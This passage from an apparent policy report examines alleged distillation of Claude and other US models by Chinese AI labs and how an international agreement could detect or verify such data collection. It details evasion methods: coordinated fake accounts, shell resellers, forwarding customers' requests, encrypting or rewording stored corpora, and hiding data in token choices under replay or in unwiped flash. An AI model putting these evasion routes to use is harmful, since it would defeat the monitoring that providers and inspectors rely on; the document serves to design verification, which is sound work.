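| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic first had to recognise that many accounts belonged together. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts sent similar traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic also saw variations of a request for careful data analysis, harmless by itself, arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The detector described earlier would have missed this pattern because it assesses one job at a time. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people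 on their own services.

The report gives no start dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long the activity continued before Anthropic noticed. MiniMax's campaign is a partial exception, because Anthropic found it while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

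None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic had published its conclusions but not the logs behind them, and it did not show how much any of the three companies' models had improved. It also had an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the accused companies and supports American limits on chip exports to China, which it argued the findings further justified.

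### Alibaba and the June letter

Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter dated June 10, 2026, to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The letter called the activity, which lasted from April 22 to June 5, the "largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the operators mostly targeted Claude's skill at software engineering and agentic reasoning.

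These figures work out to about 640,000 exchanges a day, or 26 a day for each account. One busy programmer could send that many, so the volume from a single account would not have looked strange. Anthropic wrote to the senators five days after the last exchange it counted. This suggests that Anthropic worked quickly, but the collection may have begun before April 22 without Anthropic being able to identify it.

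Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters about the accusation, and it had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article instead cites Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely used method of compressing models and says the accusations are meant to hold back China's technology.

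The letter also asked Congress to tighten export controls and to clarify antitrust rules so that American AI companies could share information about detection (RANE's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of more distillation attacks* (2026)).

### Seven laboratories

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese laboratories and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" covers all 92 days.

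| Company | Period observed in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
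| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | |

The new figure for Alibaba is more than five times the one in the June letter, and the two periods overlap. If the June count included everything up to June 5, at least 122 million more exchanges must have taken place in the next eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The June count may instead have missed a lot of traffic that Anthropic later traced to Alibaba. Either way, the campaign continued after Anthropic found it. When Anthropic banned one large group of accounts, the traffic soon moved to another.

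In two more unusual cases, Anthropic says, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 such requests through 5,380 accounts. The requests came from people doing real work, so neither their subjects nor their timing would have looked like a data pipeline. Anthropic traced suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of judging each one separately, which probably mattered more here than any test of the text.

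SenseTime's pipeline included conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. The vendors got them from other services through which people had used Claude. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, singles out such purchases as the harder problem, since the original requests may have been ordinary use. Anthropic does not explain how it learned of the purchases, but it says SenseTime also used Claude to write the pipeline and run its training. The logs of that work may have revealed the purchases.

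Anthropic claims high confidence in all its attributions, but its published evidence varies. Anthropic says much more about what Alibaba's accounts did than about how it connected them to Alibaba. The case against MiniMax rests partly on inference. A company that Anthropic identifies as a MiniMax shell resold access to American models but not to Chinese ones, including MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concludes that the shell's purpose was probably to collect conversations. Xiaomi began most of its collection as a free trial of one of its own models was ending, so Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi "may have" launched the trial to gather material.

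The exchange counts are also an inexact measure of training data. Most of Zhipu's exchanges cleaned up text it had already collected. Other companies had Claude grade answers, and Alibaba also used it for general research and engineering. Some accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so dividing the traffic among the companies must have involved some judgement.

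### The official advisory

The US government made its own accusation on September 8. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

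The advisory lists models and skills that each company allegedly copied, but its opening pages do not state how the agencies identified the companies or when anyone first noticed each campaign. According to Caixin Global, the investigation had strong backing from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the advisory may repeat some of their evidence rather than confirm it independently.

One of the lists also has inconsistent dates. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could not have used either to train the original R1, which it released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the stated period is wrong. A government that had to justify an inspection or a penalty would need a more careful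 record, though the error does not clear DeepSeek.

Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models for its new Kimi K3, as CyberScoop reported. In July, before the advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). It is widespread, but that does not answer the accusation against Moonshot. In talks that month in Chengdu, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official cited by AsiaOne. After the advisory, on September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

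### How much did distillation contribute?

The same American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the American disclosures do not quantify distillation's role.

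Outsiders would struggle to determine how much distillation improved a Chinese model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that the direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Nobody outside the company has the original model, its training data and the distilled text, and at full scale the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not help much. Chinese models do relatively well in programming and science, but this may be because those skills are easy to distil or because developers concentrated on useful skills.

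CNAS argues that capable companies in a very competitive market would not put so much effort into something that did not work. Their effort is good evidence that they expected a benefit, but it does not show how large the benefit was. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. A substantial benefit is plausible, because in the public experiments described earlier, a few thousand reasoning traces greatly improved small models.

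Some critics object more to the proposed response than to the facts. According to Caixin Global, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face published a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse a normal way of developing models with unauthorised collection of data. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) similarly describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as theft and a threat to national security.

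Negotiators can partly separate the question of detection from the argument over how much the collected answers improved the next model. If the logs are accurate, Anthropic found accounts collecting enormous numbers of answers, even if training on them improved that model very little.

### From exchanges to tokens

Comparing these cases with the small corpus of ten billion tokens requires an assumption about the average answer's length. The table uses three. The lowest, 200 tokens, is close to the median for an agent's single step in the data that Zheng and colleagues analysed. The second is the 5,000 tokens assumed for a question, reasoning trace and answer in the small corpus. The highest comes from Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who, CNAS reports, put Anthropic's 16 million exchanges at 150 to 400 billion tokens, or between 9,400 and 25,000 tokens per exchange.

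| Case | Exchanges | At 200 tokens each | At 5,000 tokens each | At Lambert's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 0.03 billion | 0.75 billion | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Xiaomi, September report | 400,000 | 0.08 billion | 2 billion | 3.8–10 billion |
| Three companies, February report | 16 million | 3.2 billion | 80 billion | 150–400 billion |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | 5.8 billion | 144 billion | 270–720 billion |
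| Alibaba, September report | 151 million | 30 billion | 755 billion | 1.4–3.8 trillion |
| Five companies, September report | 190 million | 38 billion | 950 billion | 1.8–4.7 trillion |

At 5,000 tokens per exchange, the small corpus requires two million exchanges. Alibaba's accounts would have collected that many in about three days at the average rate in the June letter, and in 16 hours at the later peak rate. All five companies together would have collected 95 times the small corpus, but less than a tenth of the large one.

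Negotiators can learn more about detection from the smallest cases. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to less than a tenth of the small corpus, but Anthropic still found them and traced them to individual researchers. CNAS mentions a campaign of little more than 100,000 prompts that Google detected. A provider that knows its customers can therefore sometimes find a collection that makes up a negligible share of its total traffic. Even Alibaba's 755 billion tokens would be only about 0.03% of three months' traffic on a service as busy as Google's APIs were in July.

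The conversion also weakens one of CNAS's arguments. CNAS says that the tokens in Anthropic's February report, even divided among the three companies, exceed R1's fine-tuning data by orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that data at 6.4 billion tokens. An equal share of Lambert's estimate would be 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. DeepSeek's actual share was less than 1% of the exchanges. At Lambert's rate, that is at most 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for R1.

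### Collections that providers missed

None of these reports gives a detection rate. To calculate one, a provider would need to know how many collections it had missed, and the reports cover only those that were found. CNAS expects the real volume to be far larger than the disclosed volume, which is a reasonable guess.

The advisory says that StepFun distilled several Claude models between late 2025 and early 2026, but StepFun is not among the companies Anthropic named in February or September. Anthropic may have missed the activity, been unable to attribute it or decided not to publish it.

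Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Anthropic accused seven companies and the advisory accused six, with five on both lists, so the same method gives an estimate of 8.4 companies (7 × 6 ÷ 5), barely more than the eight already named. The method assumes that the two searches were independent, but the agencies probably relied on information from Anthropic and OpenAI. If both searches tended to miss the same companies, the true number could be much higher. The estimate also doesn't measure how much text each company took.

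Reuters reporters found smaller collections by reading more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and using them to build 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. Those answers amount to about a thirtieth of the exchanges in the smallest case that Anthropic counted. Reuters could identify this collection without OpenAI's logs because the researchers had published what they did. If a developer kept a collection of that size secret, its requests could easily pass for an ordinary evaluation.

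### When the provider is the suspect

CNAS sorts the evidence in these cases into what users request, who they are, where their prompts come from and how their accounts behave over time. A company that sells a model directly to customers can see all of this evidence and has a strong commercial reason to look for it, because it does not want to train its competitors' models.

Under an agreement, the company providing the model might itself be generating the forbidden data. It would hold the logs, the model and the customer list, but would have a strong incentive not to look for violations. Much of the evidence that exposed the Chinese companies was of false identity, such as accounts that shared payment methods or metadata that pointed to another company's staff. A provider using its own model would not need false accounts or violate anyone's terms of service.

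| Evidence in the commercial cases | Would it help if the provider were the violator? |
|---|---|
| Many variations of similar prompts | Yes, if inspectors can search the text |
| Accounts with shared payments or metadata | Rarely, since the provider needs no accounts |
| Where requests come from | Partly, since network taps can separate internal requests from outside ones |
| Timing and volume | Partly, but honest batch work looks similar |
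| Reports from other AI companies | No, if the provider uses only its own model |
| Product plans, papers, patents and job advertisements | Yes |
| Employees and former employees | Yes |

The prompts may be the most useful of these, but hashes alone would not preserve the pattern that Anthropic saw, because the prompts were similar rather than identical. Inspectors would have to compare the text itself, perhaps on the secure computers that Cankaya proposes for replay. If they sampled one record in 10,000, they would get about 200 of the small corpus's two million records. A program might well detect 200 similar requests, but it would also find many groups of similar requests that ordinary software had generated from a template. The operator would then have to explain each suspicious group.

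Inspectors could also check whether customers exist. In the earlier example, a hidden job that made up 2% of requests needed about 480 accounts to look ordinary, alongside 2,412 real ones. If the provider had invented those 480, a random sample of 17 accounts would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A job making up 0.01% of requests would need only about three invented accounts, and inspectors would have to check more than 1,500 accounts for the same chance of finding one. Checking customers would therefore work reasonably well against a provider in a hurry, but poorly against one willing to spend a year on the work.

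Verified inference would make it easier than it was for Anthropic to catch a company that passes its customers' questions to a foreign model and returns the answers as its own, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did. If a monitored data centre did this, its answers would not match the registered model's when inspectors replayed them.

The commercial cases apply more directly when the violator is a customer. A government that wanted a corpus without using its own monitored machines might buy the text from a company abroad, and that company would have the same evidence and much the same motive as Anthropic. An agreement could require providers to report large coordinated collections. Providers would need legal permission to compare what they see, because a buyer can split its requests among them. Cloud companies that resell AI models would have to take part too. CNAS notes that Amazon promises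 customers it will not share their prompts or the answers with a model's developer. The developer may therefore know very little about purchases made that way.

The parties would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a violation and who may examine the evidence. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that neither country's law clearly defines distillation, and that this is why the American companies lobbied instead of suing. An accused government has little reason to accept a foreign company's summary of logs it cannot inspect, and the company will not want to hand over its customers' conversations. Jointly run secure computers could test the accusation and release only the result, but both governments would need to approve the test before any accusation was made.

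## How much storage the data needs and whether it could be found

Inspectors who miss the machines generating the data could still look for the data afterwards. It has to be stored on a drive or tape until somebody trains on it, which may be years later. The inspectors' chances of finding it depend largely on its size, and text takes up very little space.

### Text on drives and tapes

An English token averages about four characters of one byte each. The small corpus of ten billion tokens is therefore about 40 gigabytes (GB), and the large corpus of ten trillion about 40 terabytes (TB). Compression would roughly halve both, to about two bytes per token, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider reasonable.

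The small corpus fits on a phone or a fingernail-sized memory card. Micron's *Redefining rack-scale density with breakthrough energy efficiency versus hard drives* (2026) announces a 245 TB solid-state drive, the largest on sale in May 2026, which could hold six copies of the large corpus. ServeTheHome gives the drive's top write speed as 3 GB a second, and saving the large corpus at that speed would take less than four hours.

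Tape is slower but needs no power while it sits on a shelf. IBM lists a cartridge that holds 40 TB before compression, exactly enough for the large corpus. Such a cartridge is 0.8 inches (two centimetres) thick, according to *Fujifilm to begin shipping 40TB Ultrium tape cartridges in January 2026* (Tom's Hardware).

A high selection ratio does not make the corpus bigger. A developer who keeps one output in ten generates 400 TB of text to get the 40 TB large corpus, but can delete the rejected 360 TB during generation.

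### Keeping the teacher's probabilities

The files can be much larger if the developer keeps more than the text. A student learns more from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token than from the chosen token alone, but storing all of them is impractical. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, at 128 petabytes (PB, a thousand terabytes each) per trillion tokens of text. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) describes this storage as the biggest difficulty in training small models from saved probabilities.

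Researchers therefore usually keep only the most likely tokens. Storing 50 of them for each token of text takes very roughly 200 bytes, or 2 PB for the large corpus. The size depends on how compactly the developer stores the numbers. Anshumann and colleagues fit each entry into 3 bytes, using 17 bits to identify the token and 7 for its probability, for a total of 150 bytes for 50 entries. The less compact format in *Breaking the Token Ceiling* would need 404 bytes.

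Keeping only the most likely tokens can remove most of the benefit of training on the teacher's probabilities. Anshumann and colleagues trained students with 300 million parameters and measured a loss of 2.81 with text alone and 2.75 with all the probabilities. Keeping the 50 most likely tokens gave 2.80, hardly better than text alone, and keeping the 12 most likely gave 2.87, which is worse. The student never learns how the teacher rates the less likely tokens and becomes overconfident about the likely ones.

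Drawing tokens at random, in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, gave better results. Fifty draws usually produce about 12 different tokens, because the likely ones come up repeatedly. Unlikely tokens are sometimes drawn too, so the stored values match the teacher's on average. With 36 bytes per token, students trained this way reached 2.75, the same as students trained on all the probabilities. The largest student had only 3 billion parameters, so the method may not work as well for the larger models that matter most to an agreement.

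*Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (Tavor, Ebenspanger and colleagues, 2026) sampled more values, up to 64 for each token, but kept them only for the fifth of documents on which a small student model's predictions were most uncertain. This took 80% less space than keeping them for every document. The student's average score was 64.4%, the same as with full distillation, though it did slightly worse on a mathematics test (70.2% against 71.6%). For the large corpus, this method would need 384 TB, slightly more than storing 12 values for every token.

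Other researchers disagree about how much a shortened list loses. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) cites published work that kept between 10 and 128 values. Several studies found no harm, but in one, the list dropped tokens critical for using tools even though it retained 99.99% of the probability. The paper shows that recovering the full distribution of a Qwen3-8B teacher, a model with 8 billion parameters, takes 4,097 values. It takes less space to save the model's last internal state, a list of 4,096 numbers from which its final layer calculates all the probabilities. DeepSeek already stores teacher data this way.

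The table compares these options. The last row uses the figure in *Offline Cross-Tokenizer Distillation on a UTF-8 Byte Clock at Zero Teacher VRAM* (2026) for a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens.

| What the developer keeps | Bytes per token | Small corpus | Large corpus | 245 TB drives for the large corpus | 40 TB tapes for the large corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 | 40 GB | 40 TB | 1 | 1 |
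| About 12 sampled probabilities | 36 | 360 GB | 360 TB | 2 | 9 |
| 50 likeliest tokens | 200 | 2 TB | 2 PB | 9 | 50 |
| Last internal state (Qwen3-8B) | 8,192 | 82 TB | 82 PB | 334 | 2,048 |
| Every probability | 524,288 | 5.2 PB | 5,243 PB | 21,334 | 131,072 |

A developer who wants to hide a corpus can avoid storing the probabilities in the table's lower rows by keeping only the text and the teacher's weights. When training begins, the developer can run the teacher on the text to calculate the probabilities again. For the large corpus this would take about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, only 13% of the compute needed to train the large student. Storing the probabilities saves that compute but makes the corpus 50 times bigger. It also makes the corpus more distinctive to inspectors, because a provider has many reasons to keep customers' conversations but few to keep 50 probabilities for every token.

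Images and video need more space per example, though not enough to make them easy to find. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, each generated image accounted for at most about 1.4 megabytes (MB) of traffic. Two million images, the number of examples in the small corpus, would therefore take at most about 2.8 TB. A five-second video clip at an ordinary 5 megabits a second is about 3 MB, so two million clips would take about 6 TB. The practice environments in which agents learn to use software vary much more in size. If each were a 2 GB copy of a program with its files and tools, ten thousand would take 20 TB, or less if they shared files.

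### The storage inspectors already face

Even the large corpus would be hard to notice among the other data in a data centre. A reference design from the storage company VDURA (2026) pairs 256 GPUs with 5 PB of usable storage. At that ratio, ten thousand chips would have about 195 PB. The large text corpus would take up 0.02% of this, and the version with 50 probabilities per token would take up about 1%. The corpus could also be held in memory instead of on drives. One rack of 72 GPUs has up to 30.5 TB of fast memory (NVIDIA, 2026), which is enough for the compressed large corpus, though the rack could do little other work while holding it.

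Customer logs are even larger. If Google stored every token it processed in May 2026 at four bytes each, that month's log would fill 12.8 PB, or 53 of Micron's drives. Backups would multiply this. Real logs may be much smaller, because agents resend the same files and histories many times and a provider does not have to save each copy.

Inspectors able to read all 195 PB would need to check only a random sample of records. Opening about 15,000 would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one from the large corpus. The small corpus would take about 15 million for the same chance, which is still feasible for a program. Recognising the data would be harder, because a question, a reasoning trace and an answer look the same in a training file as in a customer log. If the operator had encrypted the drive and withheld the key, inspectors would see only random-looking bytes.

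Under Cankaya's replay system, a developer might not need a separate file. A list of the best records in the operator's traffic archive would work as the corpus for as long as the archive existed. At eight bytes per record, the list for the small corpus would be 16 MB, about the size of a few photographs.

### Wiping the machines

Inspectors could try to erase hidden data without first finding it. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes Amodo Design's first tests of a method for proving that a machine has overwritten everything it holds. The verifier sends a short random seed, from which the machine calculates enough values to fill its memory, each depending on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them, so the machine can answer reliably only if it has stored them all, which leaves no room for other data.

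Amodo estimates that wiping one of Nvidia's GB200 systems would take over 24 hours, but nobody has timed such a wipe. The engineers filled a single 1 TB drive, which averaged about 170 MB a second against an advertised 4,000, and scaled the result up to 15 TB of disks. They estimate that wiping one tray of a GB200 rack without the disks would take 43 minutes. Writing to several drives at once would save time, but very large drives would still be slow to fill. Micron's drive would take almost 23 hours even at its full rated speed.

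One reader of the results calculated that the wipe might also miss about 110 TB across a full rack, nearly three times the size of the large text corpus. This is spare flash memory in the drives that ordinary software cannot reach, so a developer would have to alter the drives' control software to hide anything there. Amodo expects that a minimal operating system could reduce the unwiped memory to less than about 1 GB, but that figure seems to exclude the spare flash. Even 1 GB could hold 50 copies of the s1 training set, whose five million tokens take up about 20 MB.

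More fundamentally, wiping serving machines does little about text that has already left them. Amodo notes that everything must be wiped at the same time, because an operator could otherwise move data from one device to another. For a corpus, that would have to include storage servers, backups and offline tapes, and wiping them all would also destroy the provider's legitimate records. Wipes are much better suited to removing a half-trained model from a serving rack, where only the declared model needs to be kept.

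### Limits on stored and outgoing data

A cap on storage would not work against text, because the large corpus fits in a sixth of one drive. To keep it out, the cap would have to leave a data centre with less free space than that.

Limits on outgoing data look more promising, because proposals for checking inference already include them as a way to prevent training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a rack of 72 GPUs serving text needs to send about 1.4 MB a second. Suppose an agreement allowed each rack 10 MB a second. The table shows how long it would take to send out each corpus at that limit, from one rack and from the 139 racks needed for ten thousand chips.

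| What leaves | Size | One rack | 139 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small corpus, text | 40 GB | 67 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Small corpus, 50 probabilities per token | 2 TB | 2.3 days | 24 minutes |
| Large corpus, text | 40 TB | 46 days | 8 hours |
| Large corpus, 50 probabilities per token | 2 PB | 6.3 years | 17 days |

The limit would not delay the text, because each rack produces only about 0.4 MB of it a second at the speed assumed earlier. At that speed, ten thousand chips need a little over nine days to write the large corpus. A limit low enough to delay the corpus would also cut off customers, who receive the same kind of text.

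But saving fifty probabilities per token would produce about 18 MB a second from each rack, so the limit of 10 MB a second would stretch the job from nine days to 17, and a limit of 1 MB a second would stretch it to more than five months. Saving Qwen3-8B's internal states for the same number of tokens would take almost two years even at 10 MB a second. Negotiators could go further and let serving machines send out only text. Few customers would miss the probabilities, and the rule would make the most informative form of distillation harder, but a developer could still recalculate the probabilities later on other machines.

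Someone could also carry data out of a data centre on a drive. Cankaya assumes that guards or cameras continuously monitor who enters and leaves and which devices they touch, which should make it hard to remove a drive from a monitored server. But the developer could send the text out over the network as ordinary answers and save it in an office that nobody monitors.

### What a search could find

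Inspectors have almost no chance of finding either corpus by physical search if the developer keeps only text. The same is true of the large corpus with a dozen sampled probabilities per token, which fits on two drives. With 50 probabilities per token, it needs nine drives, and ServeTheHome reports that one server rack slot, about 4.4 centimetres high, can hold 16 of them. On tape, this version would fill 50 of today's cartridges. StorageNewsletter describes a planned generation of cartridges that would hold up to 913 TB each with compression. IBM's figures imply a compression ratio of 2.5 to 1, so each cartridge would hold about 365 TB of already compressed data, and six would be enough.

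Only the bulkiest forms of the large corpus would be conspicuous. The internal states would need 334 drives, which would fill more than half a rack at the 140 PB per rack given on Micron's *6600 ION NVMe™ SSD* page. Inspectors might notice the drives in an office building, but not in a data centre full of similar racks. Storing every probability for the large corpus would take 38 racks, which would be hard to hide anywhere, but the developer has no need to store the data that way.

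An AI company could also buy the nine drives needed for 2 PB without anyone noticing, though an unexplained order for hundreds of drives might justify a question. In 2025 the flash manufacturer Solidigm opened a laboratory with more than 23 PB of storage in 16 rack slots, worth about $2.7 million according to TechRadar's *Solidigm packed $2.7 million worth of SSDs into the biggest storage cluster*. At that price, 2 PB would cost about $230,000 and 82 PB about $9.4 million.

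The people and records around a corpus are harder to hide than the files. Somebody has to write the prompts, build the scoring programs and decide which answers to keep. Those programs produce job records, and engineers discuss them in messages and describe the results in internal documents. The developer can't safely destroy all these records, because the corpus is useful only if a later team knows what it contains and where it is. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding it by interviewing staff, protecting informants and comparing job records with declared work than by physically searching for the files. The small corpus is again an exception, since two or three people could make it in a week and remember where it is without written records.

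## Whether outputs can be traced from generation to reuse

An agreement could require evidence about text from the moment a model writes it, an approach known as provenance tracking, because searching for a finished file is a poor way to find a corpus. Operators could keep records when a model generates the text, when somebody stores or moves it, and when a developer trains on it. If those records are missing or false, the trained model may still carry traces of the model that wrote the text.

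### Records made at generation

The simplest record is a regular report of how many tokens each declared model generated, divided by type of use, such as outside businesses, private users, the operator's own engineers and pipelines that produce training data. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would supply the totals, which reveal almost nothing about what anyone asked. Inspectors would notice if internal use suddenly doubled. But the operator chooses the category for each job, so the reports would be useful mainly as signed statements that other evidence might later contradict.

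Hashes are harder to falsify. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Naci Cankaya and co-authors, April 2026) adds safeguards to the network taps described earlier. Its gateway device overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could hide a message and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing cannot carry a signal. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can check that only hashes leave.

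Each hash commits the operator to an exact sequence of bytes, so the operator cannot pass off a different text as the original. In the design's example, each hash covers 150 packets of one token each. The model writes two answers, of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts with the remaining 40. The operator keeps an index of which text belongs to which hash.

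If the verifier later challenges the first hash, the operator uses the index to find both prompts and answers, and the secure replay computers rebuild the 150 packets and hash them again. If the operator cannot produce a match, it has either lost a record or hidden something, so the agreement would have to set a limit on lost records.

Storage is affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. The estimate assumes 100,000 GPUs that write 200 million tokens a second, with a separate hash for each token. A year's hashes would take up 200 PB, and the text with its packaging would take up 1,260 PB. Disks for the text would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Hashing tokens in groups of 150 would reduce the hashes to about 1.3 PB. Longer groups also make it harder for a verifier to guess a customer's text.

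These hashes would make an incomplete custody record. They leave out the connection details, so they show that a text was sent out but not who received it. The operator would have to add a signed label for the recipient. Inspectors also could not use the hashes to look up a suspicious training file, because each hash covers the text together with other data, such as the time of the response. They would need a second hash of each complete answer alone, and changing one comma would still prevent a match.

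An operator could also hide one text inside another. If replay tolerates small rounding differences, the choice between nearly equal tokens can carry about 0.1 bits per token. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, that is about 40 megabits a second. The operator could send out the small corpus this way in a little over two hours, and the large one in about three months. Exact replay would remove most of this capacity. Nobody has yet tested the device in hardware, although its designers expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

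### Balancing the tokens

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear sites partly by keeping accounts. Its inspectors take a site's opening stock of plutonium or uranium, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what they measure on site. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". A data centre could keep similar accounts, with each token entered once:

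- unexplained tokens = tokens the chips could have written − tokens delivered − tokens in declared stores − tokens declared as discarded

Inspectors would have to use the chips' running time to estimate how many tokens a data centre generated, because the operator's own count could omit a hidden job. Comparing that estimate with the number of tokens sent out could then provide evidence about the selection ratio (the share of generated tokens kept), which inspectors cannot work out from a finished corpus. A developer who generated 100 trillion tokens inside a data centre and sent out the best ten trillion would have to account for the other 90 trillion.

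Honest operators would also have to account for many tokens that customers never see. Providers now withhold many reasoning traces to deter distillation (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, *Watermark Basins*, 2026). Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a fast component proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. In tests reported in *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the main model accepted only 29 to 46% of the proposals. The chips do some work on the rejected tokens, so the parties would have to agree on what counts as a token written.

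The table shows how large a hidden job would be in the accounts of ten thousand chips, at the speed assumed earlier for the 40-billion-parameter teacher.

| Hidden job | Period | Share of all tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Small corpus, every output kept | One day | 0.9% |
| Small corpus, every output kept | One year | 0.0025% |
| Large corpus, every output kept | One year | 2.5% |
| Large corpus, one output in ten kept | One year | 25% |

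The job would show up in the balance only if the balance's error were smaller than these shares. Errors as large as those Erben and colleagues found in estimates of training compute could hide even the job in the last row.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Imprecise measurement is a familiar problem in nuclear accounting. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kilograms, so inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and visits. Tokens are easier to measure in one respect, because computers can count them exactly after the parties agree on the rules.

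Copying is a more serious problem, because an operator can deliver an answer and still keep it, whereas plutonium that has gone to a customer is no longer in the store. The accounts would balance even if the operator kept a copy of everything it delivered, so they can reveal only text that it generated and did not deliver. Training doesn't use up text either, so an operator could train ten models on one corpus without changing the accounts.

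Text is also easy to disguise. Changing the enrichment of uranium takes a specialised plant, but a hundred chips running the 40-billion-parameter teacher could reword the small corpus in about two days. The new file would have different hashes and probably a different length. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives a similar reason for building verification around computing hardware, which is physical and countable, while data is easy to copy and share.

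Chain-of-custody records would still help with declared data, though someone hiding a corpus would not record it. Whenever a holder moved, merged or rewrote a dataset, it would sign an entry listing the hashes of the old and new versions, the number of tokens, the recipient and possibly the number of discarded outputs. An honest buyer could refuse data without a complete record.

Retention limits would make some hoarding easier to punish. If operators had to delete delivered text after the period for challenges, keeping an old archive would be a violation whatever they planned to do with it. But inspectors could not confirm that every copy had been deleted. The limit would also conflict with keeping records longer for other reasons, such as Caparelli Piochi's proposal that providers log full reasoning traces in high-risk uses.

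### What a training run used

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template for this summary, developers state whether they used synthetic data and which models generated it. The answers are useful to the public but too general for an inspector to compare with generation records. An agreement would need a confidential list of every training file, with each file's hash, length and origin.

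A cryptographic proof could then show that a training run used the files on the list. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs that each training step used the data and weights the developer had committed to. The developer can combine these proofs into one certificate for the whole run. Researchers have started with fine-tuning that changes only an adapter, a small add-on to the model, because the proof then covers far fewer changes.

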